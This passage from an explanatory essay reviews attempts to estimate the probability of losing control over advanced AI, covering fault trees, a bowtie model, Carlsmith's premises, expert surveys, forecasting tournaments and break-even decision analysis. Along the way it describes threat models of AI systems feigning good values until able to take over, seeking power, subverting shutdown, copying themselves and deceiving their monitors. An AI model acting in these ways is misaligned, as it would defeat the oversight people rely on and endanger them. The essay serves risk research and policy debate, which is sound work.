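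Reactors are also a poor model because an AI system that wanted to keep its power, unlike a melted core, might look for the weakest safeguard. Its safeguards would therefore not have fixed failure rates like those of pumps and valves. Researchers have still estimated the probability of losing control over AI, using causal diagrams, step-by-step arguments and surveys.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

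Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than people, becomes powerful enough to dominate the world, and then causes a global catastrophe such as human extinction. In the model, losing control is not a catastrophe in itself. The catastrophe requires six conditions, connected by AND gates, so removing any one of them would prevent it.

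Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of the tree because they thought many of them were too uncertain. They meant the tree partly as a guide to where people could intervene, for instance by setting up review boards for risky research or confining an AI system.

One branch of Barrett and Baum's fault tree covers safety measures that developers might build into an AI system before it starts to improve itself, such as safe goals and a tendency to keep the same goals as it changes. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" because they could not tell whether all the measures would have to fail or whether one failure would be enough. A reactor engineer can usually settle such a question by looking at how the pipes connect. With four measures, each with an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that this branch fails is 0.8% with an AND gate and 76% with an OR gate.

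In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) later assigned probabilities to the six conditions. To show how much the estimate depends on which expert one believes, they used the published views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks a moderately intelligent AI might pretend to have good values until it was strong enough to take over, while Goertzel thinks it would give itself away first because lies are hard to keep up. Bostrom also expects human values to be very difficult to instil, and expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has. Goertzel is more hopeful about teaching values, and thinks highly intelligent minds may converge on similar ones.

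| Condition | Bostrom's views | Goertzel's views | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody builds an AI that starts the process | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not develop safe goals by itself | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
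| **Catastrophe (product of the six)** | **0.51** | **0.10** | **0.25** |

Baum and colleagues chose these probabilities and weights themselves, "with little effort" and mainly for illustration. The figures are not measurements, and they did not come from Bostrom or Goertzel. Baum and colleagues set the probabilities of three conditions to 1 only because the two men's disagreement was not about those conditions, and they suspected that the second should be much lower. If it were 10%, the 25% estimate would fall to 2.5%.

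Some of the reasoning is also out of date. Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom's view of deception a weight of only 10%, partly because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people. Lohn cites more recent evidence that models maintain deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. But even giving Bostrom's view full weight raises the total only from 25% to 30%, because Baum and colleagues assumed that accepting his view changes the chance of failed containment by just ten percentage points.

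The tree is more helpful for thinking about which safeguard to choose. Strict confinement should make containment less likely to fail, but it might also prevent an AI from learning what people value. Suppose it reduced the chance of failed containment from 0.51 to 0.3 but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.55 to 0.9. The product of the two would fall only from 0.28 to 0.27, so confinement would barely reduce the overall probability, whatever the other four probabilities are, provided that it does not affect them. An analyst would still need evidence about the size of the two effects, and Jackson and colleagues find analyses of catastrophic AI risk difficult to use directly for ranking safeguards.

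### A bowtie with six threats and six consequences

A preprint posted in June 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, gives a single probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, in which a fault tree on the left leads to a central event and an event tree on the right leads from that event to its consequences. The preprint identifies six threats, each with two or three barriers against it, such as shutdown switches, monitoring or international rules. It multiplies the chance that each threat arises by the chance that all its barriers fail, then adds the results for the six threats.

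| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that each barrier fails | Chance of losing control this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.62% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 1.98% |
| Deception about its goals | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.70% |
| Values that people can no longer change | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.49% |
| Subverted shutdown | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.18% |
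| Malicious misuse | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.48% |
| **Total** | | | **12.4%** |

A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 draws, in which every input varied over a range, gave a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

That interval is much too narrow because the program drew each input independently, so high draws for some inputs mostly cancelled low draws for others. But an analyst who underestimates how hard AI is to control will probably do so throughout the diagram. The total is 4% with every input at the bottom of its range and 30% with every input at the top. The calculation also assumes that barriers fail independently, although an AI system that can deceive its trainers may well be able to deceive the people monitoring it.

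The paper considers six consequences of losing control over AI: infrastructure collapse, economic breakdown, resource shortages, permanent non-human values, the marginalisation or extinction of people, and cascading failures around the world. It reports an expected severity of only 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, which it presents as a sign that later safeguards would prevent most of the harm. However, the formula already multiplies the score by the chance of losing control. Without that factor, the same inputs give a score of about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds the scores for six consequences that could all happen together.

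None of the probabilities comes from observed failures. The inputs are described as expert values, but many have notes attached stating that there is "no direct quote" and that the figure was inferred. The 18% for power-seeking is based partly on a survey in which AI researchers gave a median 5% chance of extinction. The calculated result was found to agree with expert estimates, but this is very weak confirmation because some of the same estimates went into the calculation.

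### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks down an argument rather than a system. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, given that the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

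| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
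| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, so it need not involve extinction. Carlsmith called his overall estimate "highly-unstable" and subjective, and all six inputs to it are judgements. He still preferred numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because numbers make it easier for people to say where they disagree.

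The first two premises concern whether the hazard will exist, which Carlsmith thought only slightly more likely than not. Someone who regards both as certain and keeps his other four figures gets a total of 9.9%. Modest changes to other premises would have a similar effect, and raising each of the two 40% figures to 57% would double the original total. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

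Some critics think that splitting the argument into many steps makes the estimate too low, a mistake they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, and ten claims at 90% each multiply to only 35%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true when they estimate a later one. If AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, they would presumably be capable and hard to control, so the chance of disempowerment should be higher than it seems today. Carlsmith himself warned that many-step arguments risk this bias.

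Conditioning on earlier premises can also lower the estimate. Carlsmith expected that a high-profile failure would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps internationally coordinated bans. After a trillion dollars of damage, governments might take measures they would not consider now, which would make disempowerment less likely. An estimator has to weigh this reaction against what the damage would reveal about the AI systems.

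The AI safety researcher Nate Soares reached a much higher estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He gave three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which imply a 77% chance of catastrophe. He thought this was a little low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen without all three premises being exactly satisfied. But the number of steps explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. To reach 77% in six steps, Carlsmith would have needed a geometric mean of about 96% per step, but his was 61%. Soares therefore treated the gap as a real disagreement about AI.

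Analysts can divide the subject into different numbers of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but makes an AI system's awareness of its own situation a separate claim. Dividing the subject differently can also raise the total. In the bowtie, where the threats are alternatives, a seventh threat of average size would add about two percentage points. Carlsmith's product summarizes one person's opinions in 2021. His list is therefore most useful for finding the premise on which two people disagree.

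### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start with what could save humanity. They consider four protections. The science may prove too difficult for anyone to build extremely powerful AI, or people may ban the research. If such AI is built, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the paper multiplies their probabilities of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier protections have failed.

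If each of the four protections has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It falls to 1 in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance, and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance. An optimist who assumes 90% and a pessimist who assumes 10% differ by a factor of nine on each protection, but by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. The paper mistakenly applies this larger ratio to the chance of survival, which is only about three times higher for the optimist. It also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each protection between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. It puts the resulting chance of destruction between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

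Cappelen and colleagues assign all these probabilities to invented characters to argue that a risk below 5% requires a lot of optimism. To reach 5%, someone who is 80% sure that extremely powerful AI will never arrive must also be 75% sure that good goals or human oversight would save humanity if it did. They give reasons to doubt each protection. For example, a ban would need worldwide agreement while countries and companies race one another, and AI systems and people may come into conflict over resources.

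They argue against relying on oversight because small risks accumulate. A 0.1% chance of destruction each year adds up to about 7% over 75 years and 63% over 1,000 years. This argument is strong over the few thousand years they consider, but that period makes their 5% a different claim from Carlsmith's 5% by 2070. They also count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful choice as destruction, but not a world in which AI systems rule and people keep much of their personal freedom, which Carlsmith might well count as a catastrophe.

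Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves the burden of proof to those who doubt the risk, because it assumes that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity unless one of the protections works. Carlsmith instead treats AI's motive for seeking power, and its success in doing so, as premises that need support. In the survival model, someone who doubts that most powerful AI systems would threaten people can express this only as high confidence in the third protection. The resulting estimate also depends on how many protections the analyst lists. A fifth one with a 50% chance of working would halve the 6.25% to about 3%.

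### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing steps, since each respondent can reach a number in any way. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcomes only where they resulted from people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%.

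The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the small change in wording seems to have affected the answers as much as many arguments about AI do. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The survey recorded researchers' answers but did not measure how often such answers turn out to be right, and skill at building AI systems does not obviously imply skill at forecasting their effects on society.

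The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included AI experts and superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on earlier forecasting questions. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, as Lohn reports, while the AI experts' median was 3%. Lohn would rather have experts state the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. He presumes that the superforecasters' certainty that one would occur was well below 0.38%.

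The superforecasters' accuracy has been measured, and none of the other methods has a comparable record. But they earned their records mainly on questions that resolved within months or a few years, often about politics or economics. On those questions they could learn from their mistakes and use base rates, meaning how often similar events had happened before. No one has a record on questions about extinction eighty years ahead. Starting from a base rate may help a forecaster resist a dramatic story, but it may also mislead them when the technology has no precedent. The tournament could not show whether base rates had helped or misled the superforecasters.

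### What discussion between sceptics and worried experts changed

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why people disagree so much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it brought together 22 people, some sceptical about the danger and some concerned. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all experts in the subject. At the start, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned participants.

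Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which group is right. The sceptics put the probability of no catastrophe by then at 99.9%, and the concerned group put it at 75%. If none has happened, an observer who initially found both groups equally credible should raise the probability that the sceptics were right only from 50% to 57%. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

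The participants therefore looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer-term risk. They discussed the arguments at length, but neither group moved far. The concerned group's median fell to 20%, and the sceptics' rose to 0.12%. This makes it less likely that the groups disagreed simply because they had not heard each other's reasons.

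One of the best short-term questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Such a report would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. But the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the groups.

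The two groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics may therefore mainly doubt that a disaster would happen this century, or that it would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Both the period and the outcome were different in this question, so the answers cannot show which doubt matters more.

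## Where a numerical estimate stops being useful

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from about 0.1% to 77%. Estimates that differ this widely can still be useful if they support the same decision. A harbour master who hears one forecaster put the chance of a storm at 10% and another put it at 60% may close the harbour whichever forecast is right. An estimate stops being useful when it cannot help anyone make a decision, and it becomes harmful when people trust it more than its basis justifies.

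### Paths that nobody listed

As critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected, no list of accidents can be complete. Missing a route to harm makes the risk estimate too low, and missing a source of protection makes it too high, so an analyst who knows only that the list is incomplete can't tell which way to correct the estimate.

Two teams can estimate roughly how many routes to harm they have missed by listing routes separately and comparing the lists. Suppose one team lists 20 routes, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all the routes that exist, there are about 30, and the two lists together contain only 25. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting the marked ones in the next catch. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that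 all routes are equally easy to think of. Real teams read the same papers and think of the same obvious dangers, so the number missing is probably higher than five. It is also useful to check whether each new incident was on a list written before it happened.

Besides adding a category for "other" accidents, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed, engineers can keep looking for accidents they have not yet identified. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Engineers start a safety case when development begins and revise it until they retire the system. According to Feakins and colleagues, AI researchers have mostly written theirs for the moment of deployment. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because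 the test planes didn't crash. A longer search should find more accident scenarios, though it cannot prove that none remain.

Showing that a risk is acceptable requires a nearly complete list of the routes to harm. An incomplete list can be enough to show that the risk is unacceptable, because any missing routes would only add to the total.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A complete list would not help if the reasoning about it were mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound, and the chance of a hidden flaw may be much larger than one in a billion.

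Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound or while it is flawed, and these cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up. The probability of each case is the chance of being in it, multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe given that case. With a vertical bar for "given", this becomes:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

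Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The last term, the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs, is then one in a million. The table shows how much this term matters for different reports.

| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
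| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

The correction hardly affects the 10% estimate but multiplies the one-in-a-billion estimate by a thousand. Almost all of the risk in the second case then comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so calculating an even lower probability would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. For anyone who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, that figure is no more reassuring than one in a billion.

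Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into wrong theories, wrong models and wrong calculations. Lord Kelvin had a wrong theory when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. A wrong calculation destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, after one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954, shows how an estimate can fail because its model is wrong. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts in a mature science and knew the stakes were high. Giving a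 range instead of a single figure did not help, because the range covered only what their model included.

The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is based partly on retraction rates. According to one statistical model, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That rate is only loosely relevant to a safety report that many physicists have checked. Flawed papers are also often never retracted, and some flaws don't change the conclusion. For example, an earlier American collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument, and their corrected argument put an even lower upper limit on the risk.

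The chance of a catastrophe *given* a flaw is even harder to estimate. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the report's estimate rises only from one in a billion to two in a billion. The formula gives good reason to distrust very small probabilities but doesn't supply reliable replacements. Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument may be flawed, but reply that even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

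The best support for a very low risk estimate is a second argument that does not depend on the first. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and similar ones produced by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. Even if both arguments failed, dangerous black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still observe. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The true chance is higher because the arguments share some physics, so one error could undermine more than one of them.

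Estimates for AI are usually much larger than one in a billion, but the arguments behind them are also much weaker. If a reader gives Carlsmith's argument an even chance of being seriously flawed, the case where it is sound contributes half of his original 5.1%, or about 2.6%. The case where it is flawed can add anything from 0 to 50 percentage points, so the total lies between 2.6% and 52.6%. Here a flaw could lower the estimate as well as raise it, and the reader has learned very little from the original figure.

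### Forecasts without precedents or feedback

In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance of extinction from AI. Their reason was that governments must justify restricting people's freedom, and that these estimates do not provide a justification. They did not object to such forecasts for research or private decisions.

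They consider three ways in which a forecaster might convince a sceptic. One is induction, which bases an estimate on similar past events, known as a reference class. Car insurers can learn from millions of drivers, but the candidate classes for human extinction caused by AI include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Neither indicates how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI system or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused also help little. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend based on them would describe current AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

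A deductive estimate comes from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how impact frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. Nobody has established a comparable relationship for AI.

Subjective estimates rest on the forecaster's judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the same kind of speculation that other people engage in. People also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate as techno-optimistic, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that term for a figure about a thousand times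 lower.

A good record might justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons, except on very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can reveal whether someone exaggerates those. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an estimate below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million questions to show which was better.

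The example overstates the difficulty, because its two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that are not rare. A tournament could ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because correct ones would produce that result only 5% of the time. Showing that a forecaster's 1 in 10,000 is too high would take about 30,000 questions, which is hard but not impossible. The more serious problem, as with the superforecasters' records, is that skill on other questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction from AI.

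One reply is that a government cannot avoid acting on some view of the risk. If a restriction costs $100 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $10 trillion, refusing it on grounds of cost makes sense only if the chance of that loss is below 1%. Leaving the probability unstated makes the judgement harder to criticise. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander objected that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development was likely to *increase* existential risk, and asked how they could be confident of it. They wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he wanted those policies to work if the risk is high as well.

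The two still hold this position and list the essay among their foundational work in *At a glance*. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, does not try to quantify probabilities and makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they argued that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than other policies. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, for instance by helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software.

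Narayanan has also made predictions. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that AI may be as transformative as electricity but that its effects will take decades. The comparison with electricity also relies on a reference class, although he draws no probability from it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on the speed of progress. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves. Anyone deciding how far to rely on the framework therefore has to judge how likely that discontinuity is, and there is no good precedent for that either.

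Narayanan and Kapoor are right that expressing an estimate as a number does not give it authority. People can test an estimate by asking the forecaster which past events it is based on and what could happen in the next few years to show that it was wrong. If the forecaster can answer neither question, listeners should treat the figure as an opinion, though the forecaster may still be wise.

### The forecasting record on AI progress

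Forecasts about AI's abilities can be checked against results. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

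That result came from only 15 problems. A reader of the post noted that GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved at most one each and three between them. Each problem counts for almost seven percentage points, so luck could account for much of the surprise. But the Forecasting Research Institute had already found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Together these results are fair evidence that forecasters have tended to predict test scores that are too low.

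Raising every estimate of catastrophe in proportion to benchmark progress would be a mistake. Faster progress is mainly evidence about when dangerous abilities will arrive, and much weaker evidence about whether an AI system would use them against people or whether safeguards would stop it. If Carlsmith had been certain that the systems he worried about would become feasible, his original 5% estimate would have risen only to about 8%. Progress could also affect his other premises, but we can't tell from a coding score in which direction.

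*What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, which allows a more direct comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on these questions. Before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that anyone using the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. The near-term results give little support for preferring either group, and most of the questions were on topics far from human extinction, such as renewable energy, weapons and AI benchmarks.

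Short-range accuracy is best used to rule out bad forecasters. If someone is repeatedly wrong about what AI will do next year, their forecasts for 2100 deserve less trust, at least where those forecasts depend on the same beliefs. A good record on one-year forecasts shows good judgement about the next year, but not necessarily about 2100.

### Harm without an upper limit

Even a well-founded probability can become irrelevant if the harm is large enough. Suppose that a restriction on AI would remove a risk of extinction but delay new medicines, and that the delay would cause a million deaths. The table compares two ways of counting the lives at stake.

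| Chance of extinction without the restriction | Expected loss, counting 8 billion living people | Expected loss, counting 10 million billion future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |

If we count only living people, the restriction is justified at a probability of 1% but not at 1 in 10,000, so the estimate matters. If we include future lives, the restriction is justified at every probability in the table, and would still be at 1 in a billion. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero gives the same infinite expected loss, so an analyst could not even prefer a 1% risk to a 10% one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

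An analyst can check whether a recommendation depends on the estimated probability by dividing that probability by a thousand. If the recommendation stays the same, it depends on the size of the harm instead. The recommendation may still be right, since future people may matter a great deal. But its supporters should defend the value they place on future lives, because a better forecast would not change their conclusion.

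In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow the same logic when they admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one patient who is having a heart attack would be much worse. Price applies the principle to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as fearmongering. He argues that the editors could not have had the evidence needed to set the danger aside, though he does not claim that it is real.

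Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound for a safety target. This rate is hard to apply to AI because a rate per flight does not translate into a rate per year or per AI system. Ord and colleagues' formula creates a bigger difficulty. If any argument about a new technology has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, showing that the risk is below 1 in 10 million also requires showing that disaster is very unlikely even if the argument fails. Few people could do that for AI, so the risk might stay above the target indefinitely.

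That is acceptable if taking a risk seriously means studying it, since the effort is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, but much less acceptable if it means banning the technology. The principle also needs some lower limit on credibility. Otherwise a stranger could demand someone's wallet by threatening to kill a trillion people with magic, a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. Ord and colleagues address a similar objection, that nobody can prove dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two dangers cancel out. Concerns about AI do come with proposed mechanisms, and leading researchers hold them, but people still have to examine that evidence because the principle is no substitute for doing so.

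Price puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict AI. These positions are partly compatible, because a small chance of disaster can justify research and monitoring without justifying coercive restrictions, especially if the restrictions might themselves do harm.

### Estimates that change behaviour

Publishing an estimate of the chance of an AI disaster may change that chance, because governments, developers and attackers may act on the estimate. Suppose that the risk is 10% without new precautions and 1% with them, and that governments take precautions only if the published estimate is above 5%. Any estimate above 5% then lowers the risk to 1%, and any other estimate leaves it at 10%, so no published figure can be correct. If governments responded gradually, so that each percentage point in the estimate took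 one point off the 10% risk, a forecast of 5% would be correct. But to find that figure, the forecaster would have to know how governments would respond.

An estimate of AI risk should not be used to choose between policies if nobody can say which policies it assumes. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that asteroid and climate forecasters can calculate the risk if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making a product people will buy. A forecaster can still estimate the risk under each of several named policies, so the reader went too far in concluding that the probabilistic approach was useless.

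Conditional forecasts like these are hard to get right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse at conditional ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not reveal what a policy does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be alarming, and that governments would pause development in 90% of the alarming cases and 5% of the others.

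| Case | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| AI is alarming | 20% | 10% |
| AI is not alarming | 1% | 0.5% |
| **Forecast without knowing which case applies** | 1.5% | 8.3% |

A pause halves the risk in both cases, yet the correct forecast is more than five times as high with a pause as without one, because governments mostly pause when they already have reason to worry. A policymaker who read only the last row would conclude that pausing is dangerous. The forecaster needs to compare the risk with and without a pause in the same circumstances.

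Estimates of attack risk also go out of date because attackers and defenders adapt. If a company has three weak points where attacks succeed 1%, 2% and 9% of the time, attackers who choose at random succeed in 4% of attempts, but well-informed attackers succeed in 9%. Once the company fixes the worst weakness, the well-informed attackers move to the next and succeed in 2%. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools were for years far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that defenders made these tools a core part of their work. An estimate based on last year's attacks can therefore be too high or too low, and it needs a date as well as a list of assumptions.

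### What the numbers are still good for

Some comparisons remain valid even when the total estimate is unreliable, as with the generators that shared a fuel tank. If two safeguards cost the same, and one stops 30% of attacks while the other stops 10% of the same attacks, the first prevents three times as much harm, however likely the attacks are. The comparison fails if one safeguard works against criminals and the other against a system that resists shutdown, because the choice then depends on which danger is greater.

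Numbers can also help people locate a disagreement, as Carlsmith's list of premises does, without resolving it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament changed neither side's views much.

Before anyone tries to improve an estimate, it is worth checking whether any plausible value would change the decision. For a measure that removes part of a risk, the probability at which its benefits equal its costs is:

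break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (size of the loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion and that each of three measures would remove a fifth of the risk. Suppose also that the plausible probabilities range from 0.12% to 20%, the estimates that the sceptical and concerned groups, respectively, gave after their discussions.

| Measure | Cost | Break-even probability | Decision |
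|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring | $2 billion | 0.02% | Worth it for both groups |
| Long delay to new systems | $1 trillion | 10% | Worth it only for the concerned group |
| Permanent ban | $12 trillion | 120% | Not worth it for either group |

The groups can agree on monitoring and on the ban without settling who is right about the probability. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the long term, but *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) reports substantial agreement between the two sides on policy priorities. Only the decision about the delay would benefit much from a better estimate, and the existing estimates are least adequate for that decision.

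The other inputs need the same check. If the loss were 100 times larger, the break-even probability for the delay would fall to 0.1%, and even the sceptical group would support it. If the delay would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, no probability would justify it on these grounds. In either case, the groups would learn more from studying the size of the loss or the effects of a delay than from another survey of the chance of catastrophe.

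## Ways to state uncertainty without a single probability

The long delay in the last example was worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe was above 10%. An expert's estimate of 25% would favor the delay, but the expert may have strong evidence for that figure or almost none, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Risk analysts have proposed several ways to report how strong the evidence is, and some ways to decide without a probability at all.

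### Three answers about one die

Lohn uses a six-sided die to explain the problem. A gambler has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The gambler has aleatory uncertainty about how the die will land and epistemic uncertainty about the three hidden sides.

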